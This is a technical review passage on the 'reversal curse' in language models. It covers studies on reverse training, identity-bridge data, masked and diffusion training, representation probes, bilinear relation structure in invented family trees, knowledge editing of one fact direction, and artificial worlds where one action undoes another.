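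Wang and Sun's result without names seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which also used a single token for each entity. The amount of data may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues trained their 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both directions, while Wang and Sun used 2,500 to 100,000 people and trained for up to 3 million steps. Zhu and colleagues' proof for the simplest model also keeps the token vectors fixed, so training can't bring two related entities closer together, as it could in Wang and Sun's models.

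If inconsistency is the problem, forcing the two representations to match should help. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the next person's internal representation instead of their name. The target is the vector that the model's own lower layers produce for that name. The model learned to reverse facts, but it did worse with more layers or when more people shared a first name or surname. When 20 people shared each name, the deeper models scored close to zero.

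Wang and Sun attribute this to a second problem, which they call entanglement. Suppose two names activate a layer's neurons in patterns α and β. If g_a and g_b are the slopes of the loss for the two people's representations, a training step of size η changes the first person's representation by

−η (α · α) g_a − η (α · β) g_b.

The second term is interference from the other person. If α · α is 1 and α · β is 0.4, then 40% of the change specified by g_b is also applied to the first person's representation. Reversal improved considerably when Wang and Sun replaced part of the model with a memory layer that keeps different names apart. Adding the memory layer to a standard transformer didn't help, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle.

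This account is compatible with the weight account. The weight account describes what goes wrong in training, and inconsistent representations may explain why a deep model doesn't learn a way around it. However, Wang and Sun's repairs relied on knowing where in the network each person's representation would be and that every name referred to a different person. A real model wouldn't have this information. They haven't shown that a large pretrained model fails for the same reasons.

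### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to give the model the missing direction. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on normal text together with a reversed copy of it. For a sentence such as "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the copy can take several forms:

- **Word reversal:** "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise"
- **Reversal that keeps names intact:** "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise"
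- **Random segments:** the text in short chunks, with the chunks in reverse order but the words inside each chunk in normal order.

They also tried reversing individual tokens. In each case the model still predicts from left to right, as if the reversed text were another language.

The first test of the method used artificial facts linking pairs of entities, half of which the model saw in both directions. After standard training, the model got none of the missing reverse facts right. With reversal that kept names intact, it got all of them right, for names of two, three or five words. With simple word reversal, it got 95.8% right for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, because a model that had learned a name backwards couldn't easily write it forwards.

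In experiments with 100,000 invented biographies, models had to identify a person from the details in a biography. The results show that recall can depend closely on word order.

| Training on template-based biographies | Full name | Surname only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| With word reversal | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| With names kept intact | 99.0% | 0.3% |

Word reversal puts the surname first, so the model can produce it immediately. When names stay intact, the model has to produce the first name before the surname, so it can give someone's full name almost every time but almost never the surname alone.

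The gains on real facts were smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent. Allowed ten tries, models succeeded 10.4% of the time with the best form of reverse training, compared with 3.9% for standard training that used the same amount of computation.

Reverse training presents each fact in both directions instead of one. This makes models more useful, but it doesn't teach them to derive one direction from the other. After such training, a model could pass the reverse test by storing the two directions of each fact separately.

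### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a remedy that doesn't require training on the reversed facts. They added statements to the training data that connect each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They proved that even a one-layer transformer can then learn that Alice's husband is Bob and answer that Bob's wife is Alice.

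The proof relies on gradient descent's known tendency to find solutions with a small nuclear norm when a weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices trained together, as in a transformer's attention layer. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and is lower for matrices with a simple structure. The weights in Zhu and colleagues' proof aren't a product of two matrices, so each weight can change without affecting the others.

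A simplified case with two people shows why the added statements matter. In the weight matrix, rows stand for the person in the question and columns for the person in the answer. Training on the fact that Bob is Alice's husband requires the weight from Alice to Bob to be 1, and x is the weight from Bob to Alice.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 0 |

The nuclear norm of this matrix is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model doesn't learn the reverse. The identity statements put a 1 on each diagonal entry.

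| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

If x is 0, the nuclear norm is now √5, or about 2.24. If x is 1, the two rows are identical and the norm falls to 2, its minimum. The simplest solution therefore links Bob to Alice, although no training sentence did.

Bob's row now favours Alice and Bob equally, so the model's choice between them depends on the relation. In the proof, Ma and colleagues represent "wife" by the negative of the vector for "husband". Training on "husband" makes the model favour husbands over wives, so reversing the sign makes it favour wives. The researchers therefore build in the converse relationship rather than having the model learn it. They justify this by noting that relations often correspond to directions in the representations of trained models.

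The method was less straightforward in a real language model. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented marriages, with these results:

| Training data | Reverse questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Only facts such as "The husband of Alice is Bob" | About 0% |
| The same, plus "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" | About 0% |
| "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" (six times), "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" | About 50% |

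The simple identity statements, which work in the one-layer model, failed in Llama. The version that worked uses an informative statement, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." This gives the result of following a relation and then its converse, so it illustrates the rule a model needs to reverse the fact. It also makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife, without mentioning Bob. A person could deduce from this statement and the forward fact that Bob's wife is Alice.

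The model often learned a shortcut instead and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy on the reverse questions also depended on the length of the names, falling from nearly 100% with single-token numbers in place of names to about 10% with three-token names. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small.

Ma and colleagues got similar results for parents and children, but they gave each parent exactly one child. In a family like Ann, Ben and Cleo's, a model wouldn't learn a reliable rule from the added statements.

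Even so, the result disproves the strongest claim about the curse, that a left-to-right language model can't learn a reverse fact unless its training text states that fact in reverse. Wang and Sun's models without names are another counterexample. The curse is better understood as the usual outcome of training on ordinary text. Standard transformers can represent a solution, but training rarely finds it without specially chosen data.

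### Separate storage and separate computation

The reversal curse is evidence against a shared store for both directions of these facts, and against a mirrored mechanism that derives one direction from the other on demand. It is compatible with two matching copies, one for each direction. Berglund and colleagues cite independent evidence from model editing, which changes a single stored fact in a trained model. An edit in one direction didn't carry over to the other.

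Models that answer in both directions may still store each fact twice, once for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of this even after masked training, which hides parts of a text so that the model can learn to predict either end of a fact.

A language model could store the two directions of a fact separately and still use the same mechanism to recall both. A paper dictionary has one section for French to English and another for English to French, and a reader looks words up in both in the same way. Adding a word to one section leaves the other unchanged. A model could likewise use the same attention heads to find the person in the question and the same MLP layers to look up the answer, even if those layers store the two directions separately. Disabling the heads would then damage recall in both directions, although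 teaching the model a fact in one direction would still have no effect on the other.

GPT-3 could reverse almost any fact in its prompt, even though the same kind of model scored near zero on reversed facts from training. This also shows that the curse isn't a general inability to handle converse relations. GPT-3 had a computation that worked in both directions, but ordinary recall apparently didn't use it.

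For the same reason, the reversal curse provides little evidence about how models handle "larger than" and "smaller than". A model that compares numbers doesn't need a stored fact for every pair, so it could use the same comparison for both relations even if it can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

To find out whether a model uses the same computation to recall a fact in both directions, researchers could teach it invented facts in both directions and then compare the components that produce its answers. Facts that the model knows in only one direction can't settle this, because there is no successful recall to trace in the other direction.

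## Models trained to fill in either end of a fact

Masked training hides parts of a text and has the model restore them, so the model may have to fill in either name in "Tom's parent is Mary". Models trained this way can often recall a fact in both directions. Most of the evidence suggests that they store it twice, once for each direction, although they also learn something general about which relations are converses.

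### Three ways to train on one sentence

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared three training methods. In the table, BLANK marks the hidden part of the sentence. "Mary" or the relation could have been hidden instead.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | "Tom's parent is" | "Mary" |
| Masked language modelling | "BLANK's parent is Mary" | "Tom" |
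| Masked fine-tuning | "BLANK's parent is Mary" | "Tom's parent is Mary" |

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) introduced masked fine-tuning in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*. The model still writes from left to right, but it has already read "Mary" when it has to write "Tom". The benefit disappeared when they used random tokens in place of the text containing the gaps, so the extra text alone doesn't explain it.

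Coda-Forno and colleagues call Tom the source and Mary the target, whichever comes first in the sentence. They used four datasets:

- **Simple Reversal:** 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with a converse
- **Nonsense comparisons:** 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon"
- **Celebrities:** Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented people
- **Semantic Structure:** a hierarchy of 110 invented categories, with facts such as "gruds are a type of abmes".

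The researchers included many of the facts in both directions in the training data, to show the models that the relations are reversible. They then tested the models on the reverse of facts that appeared only forwards in training. For Simple Reversal, they trained small models from scratch. For the other datasets, they used BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, for masked language modelling, and Gemma-3 4B for the other two methods.

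Next-token prediction scored close to zero on reverse questions. Masked training did much better, as these results for three of the datasets show:

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Training that never hides the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between the two masked methods may be due to the models, because BERT and Gemma differ in size and design. Pan and colleagues used masked fine-tuning on four other models. These models scored 90% to 95% on reverse questions about the people in Berglund and colleagues' data whose names came first in training, but 60% to 75% on a set of invented biographies. However, the scoring was more lenient, since it counted how many words of the right answer appeared.

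### Each direction needs its own practice

In the experiment shown in the last column of the table, "Tom" was visible in every training sentence. The model had to restore the other parts but never "Tom" itself, and it then failed every reverse question.

In the opposite experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on forward sentences, sometimes hiding the source or the relation but never the target. "Mary" was therefore always in the input when the model restored "Tom", and the model scored 0% on forward recall, where it had to complete "Tom's parent is". So practice at going from Mary to Tom didn't teach the model to go from Tom to Mary, or the reverse. We would expect this pattern if the two directions used separate mechanisms, and it would be hard to explain if the model derived one direction from the other when prompted.

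The two directions can also take very different amounts of training. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trained a model on biographies of 10,000 invented people, hiding a random share of each text. The model learned to give a person's birth date with 100% accuracy, but reached only 68% at naming the person from the date. Reverse accuracy was still improving after many times as many training passes as forward recall had needed. The model may have stored each fact once, early in training, and learned to look it up in reverse only later, but a simpler explanation is that it learned two separate entries at different speeds.

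### A general rule with separate facts

Two entries per fact do not fully explain the models' behavior. Training on "BLANK's parent is Mary" teaches a model to produce Tom in that sentence. The test question is more like "Mary's child is BLANK", which has a different relation word and the names in a different order. To answer it, the model has to treat the blanks in the two sentences as the same person. It can learn to do this from other facts that appear both ways in the training data, so part of the mechanism may be shared across facts even if each fact has two entries.

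Training a model on examples of reversed facts isn't enough to make it reverse other facts it has learned. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) created the Simple Reversal data and trained a next-token model on 20,000 forward facts and the reverses of 19,800 of them. The model scored close to zero on the 200 reverses left out of training. It could reverse a fact when the prompt included the forward statement, so it had learned the rule but could not apply it to facts stored in its weights.

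Not every model needs to see new facts stated in both orders. Pan and colleagues stated each invented fact in only one order, and masked fine-tuning still worked. Their models had already learned from ordinary text, which presumably included many examples of facts phrased from either end.

The models also did more than associate two names. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that after learning "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". It gave "femp" in response to "glon" only when the relation and word order made that the correct answer.

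### Two measurements inside the models

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a connection between a fact and its reverse in the models' internal activations. They recorded the activity of the MLP neurons at the point where the model had to give its answer, and compared the results for 20 facts. Their first measurement was cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the two sets of activations. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

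They also subtracted the activations for the reverse from those for the fact. They trained a linear probe to tell such differences from the differences between two separate facts. If the model used one fixed step to get from any fact to its reverse, the probe should recognise that step. The measurements would look different under different kinds of storage:

| How the model stores the two directions | Distance between a fact and its reverse | Probe on the differences |
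|---|---|---|
| Shared, with the same internal state for both | Close to 0 | Little to detect, because the differences are close to zero |
| Mirrored, with a fixed step between them | Can be large | Recognises reverses |
| Mirrored, with a rotation between them | Can be large | May do no better than guessing |
| Separate | Similar to that between unrelated facts | Does about as well as guessing |

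The distances were large after both kinds of masked training. In the masked language model, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from unrelated facts. The distances between versions of the same fact with and without its answer hidden were much smaller.

After masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't distinguish reverses from unrelated facts or from facts with the same relation. In the masked language model, it mainly confused reverses with other facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both training methods produce two distinct entries.

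These measurements rule out the simplest kind of sharing, in which both questions lead to the same internal state. They are weaker evidence against other kinds, because the two questions have different answers. Even if the model used a single table of parents and children for both questions, it would need different activations to write "Mary" and "Tom", so a large distance doesn't show that it has two tables.

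The measurements could also miss a mirrored mechanism. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can't rule out a nonlinear link, but it could miss a linear one too. For example, if the activations for four facts point north, east, south and west, and a quarter turn clockwise takes each fact to its reverse, then every fact is at right angles to its reverse, which gives a cosine distance of 1. The differences point north-west, north-east, south-east and south-west, so the probe finds no common direction. Both results would look like separate storage, even though the same rotation, which is linear, connects every pair. The probe could similarly miss the transposed matrices that some trained models use for converse relations.

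With more facts, researchers could fit a rotation to some of the pairs and check whether it predicts the others. Twenty facts are too few to do this reliably in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The finer claims about how the models organise their entries are also uncertain. Facts about the same source were closer together, by cosine distance, after masked fine-tuning than in the masked language model. But Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded from the probe results that the masked language model groups facts more strongly by source.

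Kitouni and colleagues found some evidence of a mirrored structure. They trained models on chains of three entities and plotted the entities' representations along the two directions in which they varied most. The representations formed disconnected groups after next-token training, but a regular layout after training with varying amounts of hidden text. In that layout, a similar shift appeared to connect entities across the training and test examples. But the researchers observed this pattern only in plots of entity representations and did not test whether the model used it to reverse facts.

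Editing a stored fact would test this more directly than measuring distances. Some researchers have begun to edit facts in masked diffusion models, which write by filling in hidden text over several steps. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best place to edit a fact was the same as in left-to-right models, an early-to-middle MLP layer at the last token of the subject. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that this method changes only what the model recalls from the subject. It argues that such an edit can't change the answer to the reverse question, because it doesn't create an association that starts from the other entity.

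For example, if an editor changed Tom's parent from Mary to Susan and the model still named Tom as Mary's child, that would be strong evidence of two entries, as long as the model had answered both questions correctly before the edit.

### How evidence carries over to another word order

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, by Moongyu Jeon and colleagues, seems at first to contradict the idea of two entries, because it attributes reversal to shared storage. The theory concerns a model with a single attention layer. When the model fills a gap, each visible word adds to the score of each possible answer. The amount that "Mary" adds to the score for "Tom" is

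a × Y(Tom, Mary),

where a is how much attention the gap pays to "Mary", and Y(Tom, Mary) is how strongly the model's weights link Mary to Tom as the answer.

Training on "BLANK's parent is Mary" increases Y(Tom, Mary). This also raises Tom's score in "Mary's child is BLANK", because Y(Tom, Mary) doesn't depend on the position of "Mary". Only the gap's attention to "Mary" changes with the order. Suppose Y(Tom, Mary) is 4, and the attention weight is 0.5 in the trained order and 0.3 in the reverse order. "Mary" then adds 2 to Tom's score in the trained order and 1.2 in the reverse order. If the only alternative has a score of 0, the probability of "Tom" is 88% and 77%, respectively.

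Jeon and colleagues also proved that a training step on the forward sentence improves the reverse answer, as far as the shared weights are concerned. The effect depends on whether the slopes of the two losses point the same way. For the weights that start from "Mary", their inner product is

a_f a_r [(1 − p_f)(1 − p_r) + Σ_v q_f(v) q_r(v)],

where f and r stand for the forward and reverse sentences, p is the probability of the right answer and q(v) is the probability of a wrong answer v. Everything in this expression is positive, so a small step that reduces the forward loss also reduces the reverse loss.

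The model must still attend to "Mary" when the order changes, and the way it represents position matters here. Learned absolute embeddings add position information to each word's vector, so "Mary" contributes different evidence in different places. RoPE, which most modern language models use, instead rotates the vectors that determine attention, and ALiBi adjusts the attention scores according to distance. With either of these methods, "Mary" contributes the same evidence wherever it appears.

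To test the theory, the researchers trained one-layer models on pairs of letters, always with the lowercase letter before its capital. They then asked for the lowercase letter in both orders. With sequences of ten tokens, the results were:

| Model | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, with learned absolute embeddings | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, with RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, with ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |
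| Left-to-right | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The ranking was the same with 20 tokens. Training included no reversed pairs, so the masked models couldn't have learned the new order from other examples.

This result doesn't conflict with two entries. What Jeon and colleagues call shared storage lets the model go from Mary to Tom in two different word orders. Going from Tom to Mary depends on another number, Y(Mary, Tom). Treating these numbers as independent weights, as the theory does, each kind of training sentence changes only one of them:

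| Training sentence | Y(Mary, Tom), used to recall Mary | Y(Tom, Mary), used to recall Tom |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom's parent is", followed by "Mary" | Increases | No change |
| "Tom's parent is BLANK" | Increases | No change |
| "BLANK's parent is Mary" | No change | Increases |

The theory therefore predicts both of the failures that Coda-Forno and colleagues reported. If training never hides Tom, Y(Tom, Mary) never increases and the model can't recall him from Mary. If it never hides Mary, forward recall fails for the same reason. A masked model can answer in both directions because one sentence can train both entries on different passes.

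But the one-layer theory can't fully explain the larger models. Y(Tom, Mary) doesn't depend on the relation, so "Mary" would also make "Tom" more likely in "Mary's parent is BLANK". Coda-Forno and colleagues' models avoided this kind of error with "femp" and "glon". Jeon and colleagues say their theory doesn't address how a model learns the meaning of a converse relation, or when it might reverse a fact wrongly.

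Two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, showed the expected signs. The attention scores for the two orders were positively correlated, and the probability of the right reverse answer rose during training on forward facts. After training on facts that went from parent to child, LLaDA got 76.7% right in that direction and 48.3% in reverse. Three left-to-right models scored between 0.5% and 15.9% in reverse. These measurements fit the theory, but other parts of a deep model could also produce them.

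### Where diffusion models still fail

Masked training doesn't guarantee reversal. *DiffER* describes an experiment in which researchers trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "Tom's parent is Mary", and then on questions such as "Tom's parent is whom?" They tested it with four wordings:

| Question | Right answer | LLaDA | LLaDA with the DiffER method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Tom's parent? | Mary | 92.0% | 97.8% |
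| Whose child is Tom? | Mary | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Whose parent is Mary? | Tom | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| Who is Mary's child? | Tom | 46.7% | 49.8% |

The wording of a question can matter as much as its direction. "Whose child is Tom?" goes in the trained direction, from Tom to Mary, but the model usually got it wrong. Since this question doesn't require recalling the fact in reverse, the difficulty was in connecting "child" with "parent" or handling the new sentence structure. The model did better on "Who is Mary's child?", which reverses the fact but has the same possessive form as the training sentence. When the researchers trained the model on questions about Mary's child instead, it scored 47.9% on "Who is Tom's parent?" but only 1.0% on "Whose child is Tom?"

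Facts about companies and their chief executives gave a different pattern. After training on questions that asked for a company's chief executive, LLaDA scored 83.7% on the same kind of question and 77.8% on a reworded version, "Whose company is A?". It scored less than 1% when the question was reversed and asked for the executive's company.

The training procedure may explain some of these failures. While LLaDA learned the facts, training could hide either entity, but this stage lasted only three passes through the data. The question stage lasted 50 passes and hid only the answer, so it never gave the model practice in the reverse direction. Pan and colleagues trained LLaDA without such a question stage, and it scored 70% to 91% on reverse questions about invented people, though their scoring was more lenient.

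*DiffER* attributes the failures to three causes: too few reversed facts in the training data, too little training on how relations correspond, and names that the model fills in piece by piece. Broken names accounted for 27% of the errors in one analysis. LLaDA, for example, wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" instead of "Charles Schermerhorn". The proposed method hides whole names at once, adds some reversed facts and trains the model on converse relations.

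The training on converse relations used 200 pairs of people, in sentences such as "Tom's parent is Mary. Therefore, Tom is Mary's BLANK." This training alone raised the score on "Who is Mary's child?" from 46.7% to 49.2%, and the score on "Whose parent is Mary?" only from 24.9% to 25.0%. Training the model to name the converse relation when both people were given did little to help it find the missing person.

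## Family trees and artificial worlds: one structure for both directions

Researchers have found that small models trained on invented families, or on simple worlds where one action undoes another, can learn a single structure for both directions of a fact. When a fact is learned or changed in one direction, these models also answer correctly in the other. Large pretrained models seem to behave differently. When researchers edit a fact in one direction, the model's answer to the reverse question almost never changes.

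### A thousand invented families

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, by Dong-Kyum Kim and colleagues, describes models trained on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. Everyone in a family shares a middle name and surname. Each family has 36 facts, which use eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) and are written as bare sentences such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall".

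For 500 of the families, the training text contained all 36 facts. For the other 500, Kim and colleagues left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers and later asked the models to supply them. The answers follow from the remaining facts. For example, if Curtis's son is Jacob and Emily's husband is Curtis, then Jacob's father is Curtis. This takes slightly more than reversing "son", because the model also has to know that Curtis is a man.

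Kim and colleagues trained 27 left-to-right models from scratch, each with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters. The models differed only in random seed and weight decay. All 27 learned the training text perfectly. With a weight decay below 1.0, every model failed on the missing facts. At higher settings, some models still failed while others got nearly everything right.

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at models that scored below 40% and compared them with models that scored above 98%. The low scores are about what a model would get by guessing within a family. Each family has three fathers and three mothers, so a model that uses the surname and the word "father" but ignores the first name would be right a third of the time.

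The successful models were never trained on text that stated who the fathers and mothers in the test families were. They are another counterexample to the claim that a left-to-right model must be trained on a fact in both directions to use it in both. The role of weight decay also fits Ma and colleagues' explanation of the identity bridge, in which a bias towards simple weights favours the solution that works in both directions.

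### Three forms a relation could take

Kim and colleagues then used three probes to find out how the models represented the relations. Let s be the vector for the person in the question and o the vector for the person in the answer. The probes test whether one of these formulas holds for every pair in a relation:

- **Linear:** o ≈ Ws + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector
- **Translational:** o ≈ s + v, where v is a fixed step
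- **Bilinear:** sᵀMo ≈ 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false, where M is a matrix.

The bilinear formula scores each pair of people rather than turning one person's vector into the other's. The answer is the person with the highest score.

This form has a simple converse. The score is a single number, and transposing a single number leaves it unchanged, so

sᵀMo = (sᵀMo)ᵀ = oᵀMᵀs.

If M gives a high score to "Alice's husband is Bob", then Mᵀ gives the same score to "Bob's wife is Alice". A model that could use both M and Mᵀ would have a mirrored mechanism.

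In a two-dimensional example with two couples, Alice is at (1, 0) and her husband Bob is at (0, 1), while Carol is at (−1, 0) and her husband Dan is at (0, −1). The matrix for "husband" has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying Alice's vector by this matrix gives (0, 1), which scores 1 with Bob and −1 with Dan.

| Question | Matrix | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Alice's husband? | M | Bob 1, Dan −1 | Bob |
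| Who is Carol's husband? | M | Bob −1, Dan 1 | Dan |
| Who is Bob's wife? | Mᵀ | Alice 1, Carol −1 | Alice |
| Who is Bob's wife? | M, not transposed | Alice −1, Carol 1 | Carol |

Applying the matrix without the transpose gives the wrong wife every time. A translational probe would not detect the relation, because the step from Alice to Bob is (−1, 1) and the step from Carol to Dan is (1, −1), which average to zero. A linear map would work, since a quarter turn takes each woman to her husband and a quarter turn back takes each husband to his wife.

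### What the probes found

The bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9 of the successful models. Kim and colleagues fitted it to 125 families and tested it on 125 others, so it could not simply have memorised the couples. The linear and translational probes stayed near or below chance accuracy of one-third, except that the translational probe worked for husbands and wives. Kim and colleagues found no consistent structure with any of the probes in the models that failed to reverse facts. A few of those models did have accurate linear maps for individual relations, so a linear map does not show that a model can reverse the relation.

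Kim and colleagues also tested the transpose directly. In the successful models, the transposed "husband" matrix identified wives with high accuracy in the same middle layers, and the transposed "wife" matrix identified husbands. Transposing also worked for brothers and sisters. In the failing models, accuracy was low in every layer.

This test adds little to the probe results, because of how the researchers fitted the matrices. For each relation, they looked for the M that minimises

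½‖X − AMAᵀ‖² + (λ/2)‖M‖²,

where A contains the vectors of all the people, X is a table with a 1 for each true fact and a 0 elsewhere, and λ sets how strongly to penalise large matrices. In these families, the table for "wife" is exactly the transpose of the table for "husband". Replacing X with Xᵀ and M with Mᵀ changes neither term, so for a given λ the best matrix for "wife" is automatically the transpose of the best matrix for "husband". If the probe works for "wife", the transpose test has to succeed too, whatever the model does with the vectors.

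A more informative test is to multiply the matrices for "husband" and "mother". The product should be a matrix for "father", since a person's father is the mother's husband. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this, but the products worked well in the successful models, again in layers 6 to 9. The vectors therefore have a regular structure across families, although a probe can't show that the model uses it.

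Every couple in these families also has exactly one son and one daughter, so each of the eight relations has at most one answer for any person. This makes even "brother" and "sister" inverse functions, which they are not in real families. The algebra of the transpose allows a father to have two sons, as in the earlier table for Ann, Ben and Cleo, but the models' data included no such father.

### Changing one fact in the family models

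Kim and colleagues also ran the editing test that no one has yet run on masked models. Suppose a model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, and someone edits the model to change the answer to Dan. If the two directions share a structure, the model should now name Alice as Dan's wife.

They made 50 such edits to each model, one at a time. They used families from the group with complete training data, so the model had learned the "wife" facts as well. Each edit changed only the output weights of a single MLP layer, and training stopped soon after the model had learned the new husband. They then asked the model for the new husband's wife, for his children and for the children's father.

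Both groups of models learned the new husband almost perfectly. The related answers usually changed too in the models that could reverse facts, but almost never in the others. The models that could reverse facts also kept more of their unrelated facts. The reverse answer is especially informative because the edit trained the model to produce "Dan", not "Alice", so a general tendency to name Dan more often could not have made Alice the answer.

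Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits carried over, with an R² of 0.939. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models fall into two widely separated groups, and any two properties that differ between such groups will be strongly correlated. Edits carried over best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to reach the representation while the model is still forming it.

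The edits are causal evidence that the two directions are linked in these models, but they don't show that the fitted matrix M is the link. Kim and colleagues think attention heads may implement M, because attention also compares pairs of vectors through a matrix, but they did not intervene on any heads.

### Editing one direction in pretrained models

In ordinary pretrained models, editing a fact in one direction rarely changes it in the other. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*. For example, they edited a model to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England" and then asked it for the capital of England. They used this kind of question only for relations whose reverse has a single answer, and only when the model had known the true reverse fact before the edit, here that the capital of England is London.

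A later version of the study includes Qwen3-8B, with similar results. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B.

| Editing method | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME, which rewrites part of an MLP layer | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same type | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
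| WISE, which keeps edits in an added memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The open question is hard because "Paris" has to replace "London", an answer the model already knows well. A reverse association might exist but be too weak to change the answer. But when Xu and colleagues measured the probability of the new reverse answer, most methods had left it unchanged or lowered it. IKE was the exception, which fits the earlier finding that models can easily reverse a fact in the prompt. Even with IKE, most of the wrong answers were the original ones.

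Scores on yes-or-no questions were higher, but these questions, like the multiple-choice questions about invented people, name the answer, so a model can use the edited fact in the forward direction.

Experiments with masked diffusion models show why an edit can miss the reverse question. A ROME-style edit changes how an MLP layer responds to a particular input vector k₀, which the layer receives when the model reads the edited statement. For another question with input vector k, the layer's output changes by the same amount multiplied by

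α(k) = (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀),

where C describes how the layer's inputs vary in general. If k equals k₀, then α is 1 and the whole edit applies. If the two vectors have nothing in common, α is close to 0 and the edit has no effect.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports these values for 1,000 edits to LLaDA-8B. At the position where the edit acted most strongly, α averaged about 0.6 for rewordings of the edited fact but only 0.08 for reverse questions. When the researchers added a second edit that started from the other entity, the value for reverse questions rose to 0.56. The answers followed the same pattern:

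| Edit | Reverse score, LLaDA-8B | Reverse score, Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| One direction | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, fitted to many partly hidden versions of the statement | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The score measures preference for the new answer, and it doesn't start at zero because the models sometimes had that preference before the edit. Editing one direction barely changed the score. The last two rows show that an editor can install the reverse fact too, but only by adding it separately.

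We would expect these results if pretrained models stored the two directions separately, and Coda-Forno and colleagues also found signs of separate entries after masked training. But an edit could also fail to carry over because it changes only how the model responds to "Paris" and bypasses a structure that both directions normally share. The editing method can't be the whole explanation, since Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a single layer and their edits did carry over. The models and training data were very different, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

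### Worlds in which one step undoes another

Family data mix converses with gender and other complications. Detkov and Thomson's artificial worlds isolate the rule that two actions undo each other. One type of world has 1,024 places and two actions, left and right. A step right always undoes a step left. The researchers hid a tenth of one action's steps from a model, after checking that each could be inferred from the rest. If the model learns that a step left from place 2 leads to place 1, it should be able to work out that a step right from 1 leads back to 2.

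They compared two ways of training on the same paths. For a path that goes left from 2 to 1 and left again to 0, the training looks like this:

| Training | What the model reads before predicting 0 |
|---|---|
| Next-state | 2, left, 1, left |
| Compositional | 2, left, left |

In both cases the model also learns to predict 1 from "2, left". Next-state training then shows the model the intermediate place, but compositional training hides it, so the model has to combine the two steps internally.

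Detkov and Thomson used transformers, two kinds of recurrent network and a state-space model, which processes a sequence by updating a compact internal state. They tested five rules: inverses, commutation (forward then right leads to the same place as right then forward), composition (a parent's parent is a grandparent), periodicity (repeating an action a set number of times leads back to the start) and copying (two actions always lead to the same place). Averaged across all the designs and the first three rules, models got 96% of the missing steps right with compositional training and less than 1% with next-state training. Both methods succeeded with copying and failed with periodicity. Larger models, larger worlds and longer training didn't make the next-state method succeed on inverses.

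The ability to infer missing steps also appeared late. On the inverse world, a transformer trained compositionally got all the steps in its training data right after about 1,200 updates, but needed about 16,000 to get half of the missing ones right. Someone who stopped training once the model had learned the data would have concluded that it could not reverse anything.

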